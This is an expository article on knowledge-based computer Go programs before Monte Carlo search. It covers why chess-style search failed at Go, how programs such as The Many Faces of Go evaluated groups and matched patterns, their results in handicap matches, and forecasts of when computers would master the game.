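# Knowledge-based computer Go programs before Monte Carlo tree search

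## Why the methods that won at chess did not work at Go

From the 1960s until about 2006, most programs for playing the board game Go were knowledge-based. They relied mainly on rules, patterns and concepts that programmers had written by hand, and used small searches to settle local fights. Among the best documented are The Many Faces of Go, a commercial program by David Fotland, and GNU Go, a free program with public source code. All the knowledge-based programs stayed at amateur strength. Over the same decades, programs for checkers, Othello and chess matched or surpassed the best human players using much the same method as one another. That method failed at Go because of the game's rules and because of what players have to judge beyond the rules.

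### The rules of Go

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a grid of 19 by 19 lines, which has 361 points. Beginners and many researchers use a smaller 9 by 9 board. Stones do not move, but they can be captured. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a string, and the empty points next to a string are its liberties. A player who occupies the last liberty of an enemy string captures the whole string and removes it. The ko rule forbids an immediate recapture that would restore the previous position. Either player may pass, and the game ends after both have passed. Under the Chinese method of counting, each player scores one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point those stones enclose, which is called territory.

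Most of what Go players think about does not appear in this list. They treat strings of one colour that can probably be connected as a single unit, called a group. They look for eyes, the empty spaces that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture it, but cannot fill the last point of one while the other is open, because the stone played there would have no liberties. A group that can neither make two eyes nor connect to a group that has them is normally dead, even while all its stones are still on the board. Good players do not spend moves on capturing it; they agree at the end of the game that it is dead and remove it. Whether a group will survive is called the question of life and death, and dozens of points can depend on it.

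Amateur Go players are ranked in kyu and dan. Kyu numbers fall from about 30 for a beginner to 1 as a player improves, and dan numbers then rise from 1. Professionals have a separate dan scale, which starts at roughly the level of a strong amateur dan player. When two players of different strength meet, the weaker one places extra stones, called handicap stones, at the start. Among amateurs, one stone is worth about one rank, so a 5-kyu player who takes four stones from a 1-kyu player can expect an even game. Handicaps can also be used to measure programs against people.

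### The chess recipe

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon set out the method that later chess programs refined. He first ruled out perfect play. A chess position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about a thousand possible variations, and a 40-move game gives about 10^120. A machine that worked through a million variations a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Shannon proposed instead that a program look only a few moves ahead and score the positions it reached with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates which side stands better without playing the game out.

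The chess evaluation function gives each piece a fixed value: a queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3, and a pawn 1. The king counts 200, more than all the other pieces together, so that checkmate outweighs any other gain. The score is White's total minus Black's, with small corrections for factors such as weak pawns and freedom of movement.

The program then works backwards from the scores. Suppose White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so each white move is worth only the lowest score that follows it. In Shannon's example those minimums are +1, −7 and −6, and White plays the move worth +1. The program can alternate between maximum and minimum in this way to any depth. Shannon warned that the formula works only in quiet positions, because midway through an exchange of queens one side is a queen ahead for a single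 move.

Alpha-beta search, which later became the standard method, chooses the same move as a full search to the same depth but skips lines that cannot affect the choice. Faster computers could look further ahead, and experiments in chess had linked deeper search to stronger play. Deep Thought, a chess machine of the late 1980s, examined about 500,000 positions a second. Its much faster successor, Deep Blue, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

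### Too many moves

In Go almost every empty point is a legal move. Keh-Hsun Chen, who wrote the program Go Intellect, put the average number of legal moves, or branching factor, at over 200 (ICGA Journal, 2002), compared with the usual figure of 35 for chess. The difference compounds with every move of look-ahead. According to Fotland's *Knowledge Representation in The Many Faces of Go* (1993), strong chess programs depended on searching all moves to a depth of seven or more. Seven moves make about 64 billion sequences at a branching factor of 35, and about 13 million billion at 200. Alpha-beta search reduces these numbers, but even with the moves in the best possible order it has to score about 1.5 million positions in chess and 1.6 billion in Go.

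Computers would make up a factor of a thousand in ten doublings of speed, which would take about twenty years at the rate that the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* gives for the period, one doubling every two years. But a seven-move search is also less useful in Go than in chess. Fotland pointed out that even a beginner can read 60 moves deep in a ladder, a zigzag chase across the board in which the attacker keeps reducing the fleeing string to a single liberty. After seven moves the string would still be on the board, and a program that stopped searching there might well count it as alive.

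### Scoring the position

The last example also illustrates the other difficulty, evaluation, which most people in the field came to regard as the worse one. In chess, every piece on the board is worth something, and adding up the pieces gives most of the evaluation. In Go, a stone counts for its owner only if it will survive. Take a group of ten stones with five points of space inside it. If the group lives, those fifteen points belong to its owner. If it is dead, they go to the opponent, so a program that misjudges the group gets the score wrong by thirty points. The program must therefore determine which groups will live before it can score a position.

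That study takes time. Fotland compared a chess program on a personal computer, which could examine 100,000 positions per move, with The Many Faces of Go, which examined fewer than 100. At a branching factor of 200, that is fewer than one position per legal move. Chen, too, named positional understanding as the most prominent difficulty of computer Go, and mentioned the branching factor only afterwards, as something that made matters worse.

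The strongest support for this ranking comes from *Computer Go* (Bouzy and Cazenave, 2001), a survey by two French researchers who had each written Go programs. It compares games using two measures of size devised by the Dutch computer scientist Victor Allis: the number of positions that can arise in a game, and the number of positions in the smallest search tree that would solve the game. Both numbers are so large that the table gives only the power of ten.

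| Game | Positions | Search tree | Best programs in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 17 | 32 | stronger than the best human |
| Othello | 30 | 58 | stronger than the best human |
| Go, 9×9 | 40 | 85 | far weaker than the best human |
| Chess | 50 | 123 | at least equal to the best human |
| Go-moku, 15×15 | 100 | 80 | game solved |
| Go, 19×19 | 160 | 400 | far weaker than the best human |

The size of a game does not fully explain how well programs played it. Programs did worse as games got larger across checkers, Othello, chess and full-sized Go, but they also played 9×9 Go badly, although it is simpler than chess by both measures. The contrast is even clearer with Go-moku, a game of getting five stones in a row, which a program had solved even though its search tree is nearly the same size as that of 9×9 Go.

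Bouzy and Cazenave concluded by elimination that the evaluation function was "the biggest obstacle in Computer Go". But programmers had given 9×9 Go much less attention than chess, so neglect might also account for the poor results. Bouzy and Cazenave considered this objection and rejected it, though without a test that would settle it, and they conceded that 9×9 competitions were too rare to show which program was best. The comparison between 9×9 Go and chess still rules out size as the whole explanation.

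Bouzy and Cazenave examined whether a program could avoid the problem by using a very simple score and searching until that score was right, an idea they said comes naturally to a new Go programmer. The score is the sum of the values of all points on the board. A black stone, or an empty point whose neighbours are all black, counts +1. A white stone, or an empty point whose neighbours are all white, counts −1. Every other point counts 0.

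The simple rule is very quick to compute, and it gives the correct result on a board that the players have filled in completely. But people stop playing long before that. Suppose Black has walled off a corner containing one white stone that has no hope of making two eyes. Both players regard the whole corner as Black's, but the rule counts the white stone as −1 and gives nothing for the empty points in the middle of the corner, which touch no black stone. To get the same result as the players, the program would have to play on until Black had captured the stone and filled most of the corner.

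Bouzy and Cazenave estimated how long a Go game lasts, both to the stage at which people stop and to a completely played-out board. They based the first estimate on the usual length of human games and the second on games that a program with a simple rule played against itself.

| Board | Moves until people stop | Moves until the board is played out |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 60 | 160 |
| 13×13 | 120 | 340 |
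| 19×19 | 250 | 720 |

A played-out game takes about twice as many moves as the board has points, because captured stones leave empty points that the players fill again. No computer could search 160 moves deep on the 9×9 board, let alone 720 on the 19×19 board. A program that used look-ahead therefore needed an evaluation function that could recognise much earlier, as people do, which stones were dead and which territory was secure.

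A chess program searches first and evaluates the positions at the end points of the search. A Go program has to run many small searches before it can evaluate a position at all, to find out, for example, whether a string can escape or two strings can connect. Even a fair count of territory would not have been enough. In *Counting the Score*, an account of the evaluation in the program Explorer, Müller observed that many good moves in Go hardly change the territorial score. A move that defends against a hidden threat may even seem to lower it. In Müller's experience, a program that went by territory alone played greedily and overextended.

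### The early programs and the answers on offer

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the principles of Go were "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess, and depend more on judgment". The first programmers tried to capture some of that judgment directly. Albert Zobrist's program of 1968, the first to beat a human (an absolute beginner), used an influence function, a formula by which each stone spreads a value over nearby points. Zobrist's *Complex Preprocessing for Pattern Recognition* describes how the program gave each stone +50 or −50 according to colour, then went over the board several times, adding 1 to a point for every neighbour with a positive number and subtracting 1 for every neighbour with a negative one. Regions of one sign marked out the groups. Jon Diamond's program of 1973, probably the first to apply alpha-beta search to Go, also beat a beginner and reached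 about 20 to 25 kyu. Reitman and Wilcox (1979), in *The Structure and Performance of the INTERIM.2 Go Program*, presented a program that divided the board into zones, reasoned about groups and looked ahead only to achieve particular goals. It beat a 22-kyu player. The next advance came from patterns, which are stored arrangements of stones, each paired with a suitable move. Mark Boon's Goliath used them intensively and won the world computer championship three times from 1989 to 1991, as Boon (2013) recalled. *Computer Go 1988, 1994 and 2000*, a comparison of three sample games, attributes the success of Goliath and its rivals to better knowledge of attack and defence.

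By the end of the twentieth century there were three approaches to choosing a move. Most programmers took the same one as Goliath and coded human knowledge. Shirayanagi's *Knowledge Representation and Its Refinement in Go Programs* gave the common reasoning that the whole game tree is too large to search, so search must stay local and strategic knowledge from human players must guide the larger decisions. Fotland also held that Go needed a knowledge-intensive approach.

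Chess programmers used brute force, searching the whole board and relying on faster machines to search deeper. Chen called this approach "powerless in Go". Bouzy and Cazenave doubted that even much greater computing power would make it efficient, because so many of the legal moves in a Go position are plainly bad.

The remaining approach was to play a position out to the end many times with largely random moves and average the results. A program that does this does not need to judge unfinished positions, because every sampled game ends on a filled board, where the simple count of +1 and −1 is correct. Bouzy and Cazenave reported that a very simple program with hardly any knowledge of Go had used this technique to beat much more complex conventional programs on the 9×9 board.

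## The case for coded knowledge, and how its programs chose a move

Evaluating a position took so much computation that a program could score only a few per move. Fotland argued that it therefore needed knowledge of Go to pick out the moves worth evaluating. Knowledge also gave some protection against mistakes. The Many Faces of Go played the move with the highest score, and if it had scored all 200 or so legal moves, one might well have come out on top only because the program had misjudged a fight. Fotland tried to let it score only reasonable moves, so that an error in the evaluation was less likely to produce a terrible one.

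The argument is convincing for a program whose evaluation is slow and sometimes badly wrong, but it does not apply to a quick evaluation that involves no judgement of groups, such as averaging the results of random games.

Fotland wrote The Many Faces of Go alone and part time. In 1993, after ten years of work, the part that played Go had about 30,000 lines of C, plus databases of patterns and of joseki, the standard sequences of corner moves. Fotland's 1997 outline, in the Nippon Foundation's online library, gives figures for speed and search depth. By 2008 Fotland had combined this engine with Monte Carlo search, according to the Game AI Forum's *Many Faces of Go*.

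### From stones to groups

Before each move the program built a description of the board, beginning with strings. It recorded each string's stones, liberties and enemy neighbours, and updated the record whenever a stone went on or came off the board.

It also looked for links between strings of the same colour. Two strings had a possible connection if a liberty of one lay in a straight line with a stone of the other, at most three points away. About 1,500 lines of code graded each connection on a scale from "already cut" to "connected solidly".

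Bouzy and Cazenave give a simple example of a secure link. Two black strings do not touch but share two liberties. If White plays on one liberty, Black plays on the other and joins the strings. Black does not need to connect them in advance, so a program can count both strings as one group. In other positions, whether the strings connect depends on who moves first. A program can check this with two small searches, one starting with Black and one with White.

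Eyes took more code, about 2,400 lines. The program examined each block of empty points fully or partly surrounded by stones of one colour. It estimated how many eyes the block would provide if its owner moved first, if the opponent moved first, and if the opponent made two moves in a row. For example, three enclosed points in a line make two eyes if the owner plays in the middle, but only one if the opponent plays there. There were so many shapes to tell apart that Fotland would have used stored patterns for eyes instead of code if he had started again.

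The program then gathered securely connected strings into groups and graded each group's strength. The grade depended on the eyes the group already had and on its other ways of reaching safety, such as extending along the edge, running into the open, connecting to a friendly group or capturing a weak enemy. By 1997 the program used 23 grades.

### Evaluation that calls search

In chess, the search calls the evaluation function, but in Go the evaluation function also calls searches. Bouzy and Cazenave regarded this as unique to Go among comparable games. These small searches settle facts on which the score depends, rather than choosing a move.

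The Many Faces of Go ran a tactical search on every string with four or fewer liberties to determine whether the opponent could capture it by moving first, and whether it was lost even if its owner moved first. A string counted as safe once it reached five liberties or two eyes. Since the only results were capture and escape, the program did not need to run its slow evaluation at the end of each line. It could examine about 10,000 positions a second and look up to 80 moves ahead, according to the Nippon Foundation outline. That was deep enough to follow a ladder across the board.

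The search could go so deep only because it was narrow. After the first five moves or so, it tried only one or two alternatives at each turn. This is risky unless the program ranks moves well. Fotland estimated that the program put the best move first about 90 percent of the time.

A full evaluation of the board was far slower than tactical search. A personal computer with a 166-megahertz Pentium processor could do three or four evaluations a second, so each took about as long as searching 3,000 positions tactically. Choosing a move required about a hundred evaluations, which took about half a minute.

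Knowledge also reduced the work of tactical search. In an example from Bouzy and Cazenave, a program with simple rules for choosing moves needed a tree of 31 positions to prove that two black stones were connected. With better rules and patterns, it needed only 7. For ladders, Goliath placed the whole zigzag of stones at once and analysed only the final position, which saved time in 80 percent of the ladders it calculated.

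Local search did best on problems with clear limits. GoTools, a specialised program by Thomas Wolf, solved life-and-death problems at the level of a 5-dan amateur, but only if the opponent had completely enclosed the group and no more than thirteen points were empty. It was therefore of little use to a program playing a whole game, in which many threatened groups can still escape, connect or capture a neighbour. Programs also treated local fights as more or less independent, although a single move may affect two at once. Bouzy and Cazenave conceded that this assumption was wrong in theory, but thought programs could not get results without it.

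### Influence and the score

After grading the groups, the program used an influence function to divide up the empty areas. Each stone spread a value over the points around it in inverse proportion to distance, so a point two away received half as much as a point one away. The starting value depended on the strength of the stone's group. Dead stones spread a negative value, since they were in effect the opponent's. Influence did not pass through other stones or connections.

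Fotland chose this formula because it gives a constant value inside an enclosed area, whatever its size. Roughly speaking, a wall around an area twice as wide has twice as many stones, and each adds half as much at the centre. Go Intellect's formula halved the value with every step, so a stone four points away counted one-eighth as much as an adjacent stone, instead of one-quarter. The middle of a large enclosure therefore received much less than the middle of a small one.

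Each point on the board finally got a number between +1 and −1, according to which player controlled it and how firmly, and the score was the sum of these numbers. A hopeless white stone in Black's corner counted for Black, along with the empty points around it, whereas the simple count described earlier would have credited the stone to White.

A dead group makes the enemy groups around it safer. Bouzy's program Indigo allowed for this by repeating part of its evaluation. When it found a dead group, it changed the group's colour, merged it with the enemy groups around it and checked the remaining groups again, until it found no more dead ones.

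### Proposing moves

The Many Faces of Go also set a strategy before each move. It classified the game as opening, middle game or endgame, and rated its standing on a five-step scale from more than 40 points ahead to more than 20 behind. When far ahead, it played extra moves to secure large captures. When far behind, it tried unsound invasions. It also marked certain groups as urgent, mainly large ones and ones that kept enemy groups apart. If it found a reasonable move to attack or defend an urgent group, it considered no other moves.

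Candidate moves came from rules, joseki and patterns. About 200 rules covered situations such as extending along the edge, rescuing a threatened string, invading, and answering an opponent who adds a stone to a dead group. Some applied only under a particular strategy. The rule for filling worthless neutral points, for example, worked only in the endgame. Each rule had text attached, so the program could display a reason for its move, which also helped Fotland find mistakes.

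The joseki database held over 36,000 moves, many of them from published books. Fotland typed them in with a special editor at about 400 an hour, which would have taken about 90 hours. The program used labels on the moves to decide when to play them. It avoided complex moves and tricks unless it was behind. It never played moves labelled as bad, but the database included them so that the program could answer them correctly.

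There were also several hundred patterns, each covering an area of 8 by 8 points. For each point, a pattern allowed one or more of three possibilities: a black stone, a white stone, or nothing. It could set further conditions, such as requiring a certain stone to have at least two liberties. Each pattern came with a small tree of moves to try.

### The cost of matching patterns

Fotland planned at least 1,000 patterns, and speed became a problem at that number. A pattern may occur at any of the board's 361 points. Rotating and mirroring it gives eight orientations, and swapping the colours doubles that to sixteen versions. Checking every possibility takes 1,000 × 361 × 16 comparisons, or about 5.8 million.

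Each comparison used three 64-bit maps of the board and three of the pattern, with one bit for each point of the area. The board's maps showed which points were black, white or empty, and the pattern's maps showed where it allowed black, white or an empty point. The program combined each board map with the corresponding pattern map by a logical AND, which left a 1 wherever the board had something the pattern allowed. It then merged the three results with a logical OR, and the pattern matched if all 64 bits were 1. The program worked on eight bits at a time, so each comparison took 24 ANDs, 16 ORs and 8 checks, or 48 operations. The 5.8 million comparisons for a single position therefore took almost 300 million operations.

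Fotland reduced the number to about 350,000:

| Method | Reduction | Operations left |
|---|---|---|
| Compare everything | none | 300 million |
| Check only patterns filed under the same code | 20 times | 15 million |
| Check only about 50 points near the last move | 7 times | 2.1 million |
| Compare 32 bits at a time and stop at a mismatch | 6 times | 350,000 |

The code was an eight-bit number that the program calculated from the stones in an area. Most patterns that could not fit those stones were filed under other codes, so the program never checked them. A pattern that allowed anything at some points could fit several codes, and on average it appeared under three. A move changes only a small part of the board, so the program could also reuse its earlier matches everywhere else. When a pattern failed on the first 32 bits, as most did, the program could skip the rest of the comparison.

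Even after these savings, the program matched the full set of patterns only once per move and used a small subset during look-ahead. Pattern matching then took about 1.5 percent of its time. By 1997 the program had 1,100 patterns.

Finding useful patterns was harder. The program could replay a professional game and store the surrounding pattern whenever it had not considered the professional's move. This helped much less than Fotland had expected. The local arrangement of stones did not explain many of the moves, because they belonged to fights too large for an 8 by 8 pattern or the professional had chosen them by reading far ahead. Fotland did not measure the effect, but this explanation suggests that stored patterns could contribute only a limited amount.

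### Trying out the candidates

According to Fotland's 1997 outline, the program searched the best 5 to 10 candidates. It played out each suggested move or sequence on its internal board and rejected those that achieved none of its goals. For a joseki, it played out the whole variation and evaluated the final position, which helped it choose a variation that worked well with the neighbouring corners.

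Next the program continued the search until the position was quiet, which in Go means that no group's life or death depends on who moves next. To reach such a position, it repeatedly generated moves to save or kill any unsettled groups. It then counted the score and added a bonus for the player with the next move. The bonus fell from 7 points at the start of the game to 1 point from move 220, as the remaining moves became less valuable. Finally, the program chose the candidate with the best score.

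Choosing the move that gains the most points can be a mistake, because a win by one point is as good as a win by fifty. A player who is ahead should prefer a safe small gain to a risky large one. Chen (2004), in *Maximizing the chance of winning in searching Go game trees*, called the usual reliance on territory scores "inherently flawed" and proposed that programs compare their estimated chances of winning instead. Fotland's rules for playing safe when far ahead were a rough substitute for such estimates.

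Programs also saved time by keeping results from one move to the next. Müller reported in computer-go.info's *1998 Ing Computer Goe Cup* (1998) that Explorer avoided about 93 percent of its pattern calculations and 75 percent of its tactical ones this way. But a program could keep a result that was no longer true, for example after a new stone on the far side of the board blocked a ladder. In test games, The Many Faces of Go missed a necessary recalculation about once in 1,000 moves.

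### Other designs

Other knowledge-based programs combined the same components in different proportions. Handtalk considered only about 4 moves at the whole-board level and did little search. Chen Zhixing, a retired chemistry professor, wrote it in assembly language and thought that many things mattered more than search.

Chen Zhixing found look-ahead much more successful in a related program, Wulu, than in Handtalk. According to his account on computer-go.info, the 1996 version of Wulu did not look ahead and was too weak in the later part of the game. The 1998 version looked ahead, and would have been much weaker without it. Wulu could look ahead more than Handtalk because its influence function was simpler, which left more time for search. At each point, the function counted only the nearest stone of each colour, with a value of 6 if it was adjacent, 5 if it was diagonal, and 3 or 2 if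 it was slightly further away.

Go Intellect, by Keh-Hsun Chen, had about 20 move generators, most with a particular goal such as attacking a group. Each generator gave its candidate moves a weight. The program combined these weights in proportions that depended on the state of the game, and a final check removed obvious errors. If one move was clearly ahead, the program played it without searching. Otherwise it tried out the best candidates, a dozen or so according to Chen's 1997 outline, and analysed each resulting position afresh.

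Michael Reiss's Go4++ relied less on rules and more on computing power. It calculated how likely stones were to connect and derived almost everything else from this data. It used about 15 general patterns to select candidate moves, roughly 40 according to Bouzy and Cazenave and 50 according to Reiss and Burmeister. It then estimated the territory after each one and played the move with the highest estimate, without considering the opponent's reply except in local fights. This design needed a powerful computer, but it usually coped well with strange moves that a programmer writing rules would not have foreseen. It also meant that Reiss, a 2-kyu player, did not need to be as strong at Go as the other leading programmers.

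In *Current Concepts in Computer Go*, Baudis (2010) put GNU Go in the same class as the older versions of Fotland's The Many Faces of Go, which combined alpha-beta search with hand-coded patterns. Baudis added that GNU Go often missed moves because it discarded too many candidates. Any program that relies on knowledge to limit its search runs this risk, because the search never examines the right move if no rule or pattern proposes it.

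## How strong the programs became, and what people forecast

Fotland reported that his program, The Many Faces of Go, was ranked 13 kyu in the United States in 1993. Bouzy and Cazenave reported that Handtalk later earned a Japanese 3-kyu diploma by winning its games against people. Baudis put GNU Go in the same class as older versions of The Many Faces of Go. Yet in 2006, after several more years of development, a Taipei Times article ranked the best program at only about 9 kyu. Ranks differ somewhat between countries, but a larger reason for the discrepancy is probably that a program's results depended heavily on its opponent.

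### The Ing prizes

The Ing Foundation, a Taiwanese sponsor of Go, ran the longest series of tests against people. It held a yearly computer championship until 2000, and each year's winner then played three young Go players. According to computer-go.info, the opponents in later years were trainee professionals, mostly in their early teens and about as strong as a 6-dan amateur. A program that won two of the three games earned a prize, and the next prize required the same result with fewer handicap stones.

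| Year | Program | Handicap stones | Games the program won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Goliath | 17 | 3 of 3 |
| 1991 | Goliath | 15 | 0 of 3 |
| 1993 | Handtalk | 15 | 1 of 3 |
| 1994 | Go Intellect | 15 | 0 of 3 |
| 1995 | Handtalk | 15 | 2 of 3 |
| 1995 | Handtalk | 13 | 2 of 3 |
| 1996 | Handtalk | 11 | 0 of 3 |
| 1997 | Handtalk | 11 | 2 of 3 |
| 1998 | The Many Faces of Go | 9 | 0 of 3 |
| 1999 | Go4++ | 9 | 0 of 3 |
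| 2000 | Wulu | 9 | 0 of 3 |

If one stone is worth one rank, a program that needs 17 stones against a 6-dan player is about 12 kyu, and one that needs 11 is about 6 kyu. By this rough measure, the programs gained six ranks between 1991 and 1997. It is rough because three games are a small sample and the opponents varied. The opponents in 1993 were 12-year-olds ranked 3 dan, and those in 1995 were a nine-year-old and two ten-year-olds. The results at nine stones are more consistent, since three different programs lost all nine games.

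The top prize, for winning four out of seven games without a handicap, was 40 million Taiwanese dollars, or about US$1.4 million. It lapsed in 2000, when no program had yet won at nine stones.

### Wins against enormous handicaps

Even 6 kyu seems too high given some other games of the period. In July 1997 Janice Kim, a 1-dan professional, gave Handtalk 25 stones and still won. If Handtalk had really been 3 kyu, nine or ten stones should have been enough for an even game. Müller (2003) wrote in *Computer Go Game Records* that Kim won "by only a few points", so 25 stones was close to the largest handicap she could give and still win.

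Kim's game took place at the 1997 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, but two published accounts date it a year late. Bouzy and Cazenave placed it at the 1998 conference, and Müller (2001), in *Two Representative Computer Go Games*, put it a few weeks before August 1998. Müller's own list of game records assigns it to the 1997 conference. Peterson (1997), in *Silicon Champions of the Game*, reported on that conference the week it took place in Providence, Rhode Island, and named Handtalk among the programs on show. Mechner (1998), in *All Systems Go*, an article in a magazine's first issue of 1998, also set the game in Providence "this past July".

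The moves of Kim's game are lost, but those of a game with an even larger handicap survive. In August 1998, at the US Go Congress in Santa Fe, Müller gave The Many Faces of Go 29 stones and beat it by six points. The program won the Ing Cup a few months later. Müller was a 6-dan amateur, so 18 stones would have been a fair handicap even if the program had still been 13 kyu, as it was in 1993.

Müller began by scattering stones around the board to look for weaknesses, and the program defended well. In the lower left, Müller secured one group through a confused ko fight and used it as a base for further attacks. By move 85 the program's group in that corner was down to one eye. The program then spent too many moves on a failed rescue and on attacking loose white stones in the centre. Later Müller cut off a second group, in the lower right, and killed it. The two captures made the game close,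 and Müller overtook the program in the endgame.

Müller judged most of the program's moves reasonable, but thought it should have protected its huge lead with slow, safe moves instead of fighting a stronger player on even terms. The rules for playing safe that Fotland had listed in 1993 were for keeping enemy groups dead, not for protecting the program's own groups. Müller considered whether a calmer program would have held out, and cited Kim's win over Handtalk as evidence that it would not have.

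### Why the ratings flattered the programs

In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, a 5-kyu amateur, gave Handtalk a handicap of 17 or 20 stones (computer-go.info gives both figures) and won. If Handtalk had been 3 kyu, he should have needed a two-stone handicap himself. Gailly had played many games against the program to find its weaknesses. The commercial version he used may have been weaker than the one that competed for the Ing prizes, but according to the website, his practice mattered more. By the site's estimate, someone who keeps playing the same program can improve their results by nine stones or more.

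By contrast, the two young players who lost to Handtalk in 1995 while giving 13 stones had played it only once before. A knowledge-based program kept making the same mistake until its author changed the code, so a rating based on first games overstated how well it would do against a regular opponent.

In a later exchange on the computer Go mailing list, Müller recalled that the players had agreed on three tries and that the first one succeeded, so practice against the particular program does not explain the win. Müller had not trained for such extreme handicaps, but had written Explorer and knew how Go programs go wrong. Müller had also just beaten Fotland's smaller program Igowin at every level on the 9×9 board. Müller planned to avoid losing outright at each move, to isolate and kill groups, and to give the program "enough chances to confuse itself".

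The one-stone-per-rank rule also assumes that players make mistakes of a size typical of their rank. But these programs mixed long stretches of sensible play with occasional blunders that could lose a whole group. A strong opponent could provoke more blunders by complicating the game. In another game from Müller's list, the professional Michael Redmond gave The Many Faces of Go nine stones and reportedly won by 367 points.

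### Why progress stalled

At the US computer championship of 2000, The Many Faces of Go trailed a newer program, SmartGo, until well into the middle game. Fotland's explanation, published on computer-go.info, was that a bug in the part of Many Faces that proposed moves for tactical search led it to count a dead group in the upper right as alive, which "caused a lot of bad moves."

One error could have spread through the program's evaluation, because the program used the strength of each group to work out influence, territory and the safety of neighbouring groups. If it counted a dead group as alive, it would credit that group with territory the group could not hold and rate the enemy stones around it as weaker than they were. It would then score every candidate move based on the same mistake.

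The Many Faces of Go still won, by killing everything SmartGo had in the lower left. Matches between programs often failed to expose their weaknesses, because the opponent had similar ones. By 2000 most of the leading programs also preferred to surround territory quietly and avoid fights, a style that, according to *Computer Go 1988, 1994 and 2000*, "hides much of the inherent complexity of Go". Even in quiet games a single fault could lose many points. In the deciding game of the 1999 Ing Cup, Goemate, the successor to Handtalk, made a pointless retreat that Müller attributed to a bug. The retreat lost more than 10 points, and Goemate lost the game by 13.

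Programs analysed each part of the board more or less separately, so fixing bugs would not have been enough. Müller killed the second group in the 29-stone game through a hidden dependency between two areas that each seemed to contain a safe eye. If one move threatens both areas, the defender can save only one. A program that examines each area alone finds an eye in both and classifies the group as safe. To find the danger, it has to search the two areas together, and the computation required rises steeply as more areas are involved.

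Programmers also could not easily write enough rules to propose every good move, and extra computing time did not supply the missing rules. Peterson noted that early chess programmers had also found it extremely difficult to give a selective program enough knowledge to avoid major mistakes.

Once chess programmers had their programs search every move, the programs improved steadily as computers got faster. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, a Deep Blue engineer, wrote in *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) that looking one move further ahead added 200 to 300 rating points. That is enough to win about four games out of five against the unimproved program.

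Knowledge-based Go programs had no comparable source of improvement. The Many Faces of Go tried 5 to 10 candidate moves on the whole board, so looking one move further along every line would have taken 5 to 10 times as long, and its evaluation would still have misjudged some groups at the end of those lines. More time did help in some situations. In the game against SmartGo, the program missed a chance to kill a corner because its life-and-death search ran out of time. But a faster computer would not have fixed the bug in the move generator.

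The overall record suggests the gains were small. Between 1997 and 2006 computers became more than 20 times faster, at one doubling every two years. Charles Matthews, a 3-dan player in Cambridge, thought the best programs might have improved from 8 kyu to 7 kyu over roughly that period. The Taipei Times reported that he doubted even this, because a 3-dan player should struggle to give a 7-kyu opponent nine stones, and that was not his experience against the programs. There was still some progress. Gailly beat Go++, a later name for Go4++, while giving it 20 stones in 1998, but lost to it while giving only nine in 2003.

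Researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge tried to get the knowledge from game records instead of writing it by hand. They fed about 180,000 professional games into a database, which their program used to pick the best available move in about 10 milliseconds. Thore Graepel, one of the researchers, said it played at about 10 kyu. That was almost the level the Taipei Times gave for the best program after decades of hand-coding. But further improvement would depend on recognising when groups were in danger, which was also the problem that held back the hand-written programs.

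### Forecasts of a long wait

David Levy, a chess master who had followed game-playing programs since the 1960s, correctly forecast that no Go program would win a match against a professional by 1994. He then began predicting that programs would reach world-champion level in about 2035, as he recalled in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play*.

One reason was the number of moves, and the other was that strong Go players often could not explain why a move was best. They would say that one side had "better shape", for example, without being able to define or quantify it. Levy reasoned that programmers could hardly make rapid progress if they could not get this knowledge from experts. The argument fits programs that depended on such knowledge, but it would not apply to a program that could learn shape from examples or play well without it.

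Levy's forecasts deserved some attention. In 1968 he bet that no computer would beat him at chess within ten years, and he won. He later named 1997 as the first year in which a program would defeat the world chess champion. But a date for Go was much closer to a guess, because forecasters had no measured relation between search depth and strength to extend, as they did in chess.

Others expected a longer wait. In 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go, and Fotland called brute-force search worthless for the game.

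In 2006 the Taipei Times printed a calculation by Bob Myers, who ran a website about Go, of when computers would be powerful enough to play Go with a chess-like approach. Myers estimated that evaluating a Go position took at least 100 times as long as evaluating a chess position, and that Go had four times as many moves at each turn. The approach would then need about 10^27 times as much computing power for Go as for chess. If computing power doubled every 18 months, a suitable computer would arrive "sometime in the 22nd century".

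The result depends almost entirely on how far ahead the program has to look. The disadvantage multiplies by four with each move, so Myers's total implies a search about 42 moves deep (100 × 4^42 is about 2 × 10^27). Deep Blue typically looked 12 moves ahead in all variations. At that depth the factor is about 1.7 billion, and at the same rate of doubling, a fast enough computer would exist in about 46 years, around 2052. Neither figure accounts for alpha-beta search or other ways of skipping useless lines.

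### Hsu's case for chess-style search

In a 2007 article, Hsu, then at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, predicted that engineers could build a world-champion-level Go machine within ten years, using the same kind of search as Deep Blue. Go programmers who belittled brute force reminded Hsu of the chess experts of 40 years earlier. Deep Blue probably evaluated a single position no better than a middling amateur would, but it evaluated 200 million positions a second.

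The first part of the argument dealt with the number of moves. Alpha-beta search reduces the effective branching factor to about its square root. Hsu proposed combining it with null-move pruning, a shortcut that Deep Blue had not used. When a player is far ahead in some line, the program has that player pass, so the opponent moves twice in a row, and searches the result to a reduced depth. If the player is still far ahead, the program treats the line as good for that player and stops searching it. This can fail in chess, because players may not pass and having to move is sometimes fatal. Go allows passing, so the problem does not arise.

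Hsu wrote that the two methods together appear to reduce the branching factor to about its fourth root when a program uses the shortcut repeatedly in one search. A 12-move search with 200 choices at each turn contains about 4 × 10^27 sequences. The square root of that number is about 64 trillion, and the fourth root is about 8 million. Hsu's figure for chess, with alpha-beta alone, was about 4 billion. A machine no faster than Deep Blue could therefore look 12 moves ahead in Go if it did not have to evaluate the final positions properly.

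Evaluating positions was the harder part. Hsu estimated that a program might need to search between 1,000 and 1,000,000 positions to decide whether one group would live. A typical board could have more than ten such groups, and the fate of each could affect its neighbours. In the worst case, a million possibilities for each of ten groups would give 10^60 combinations.

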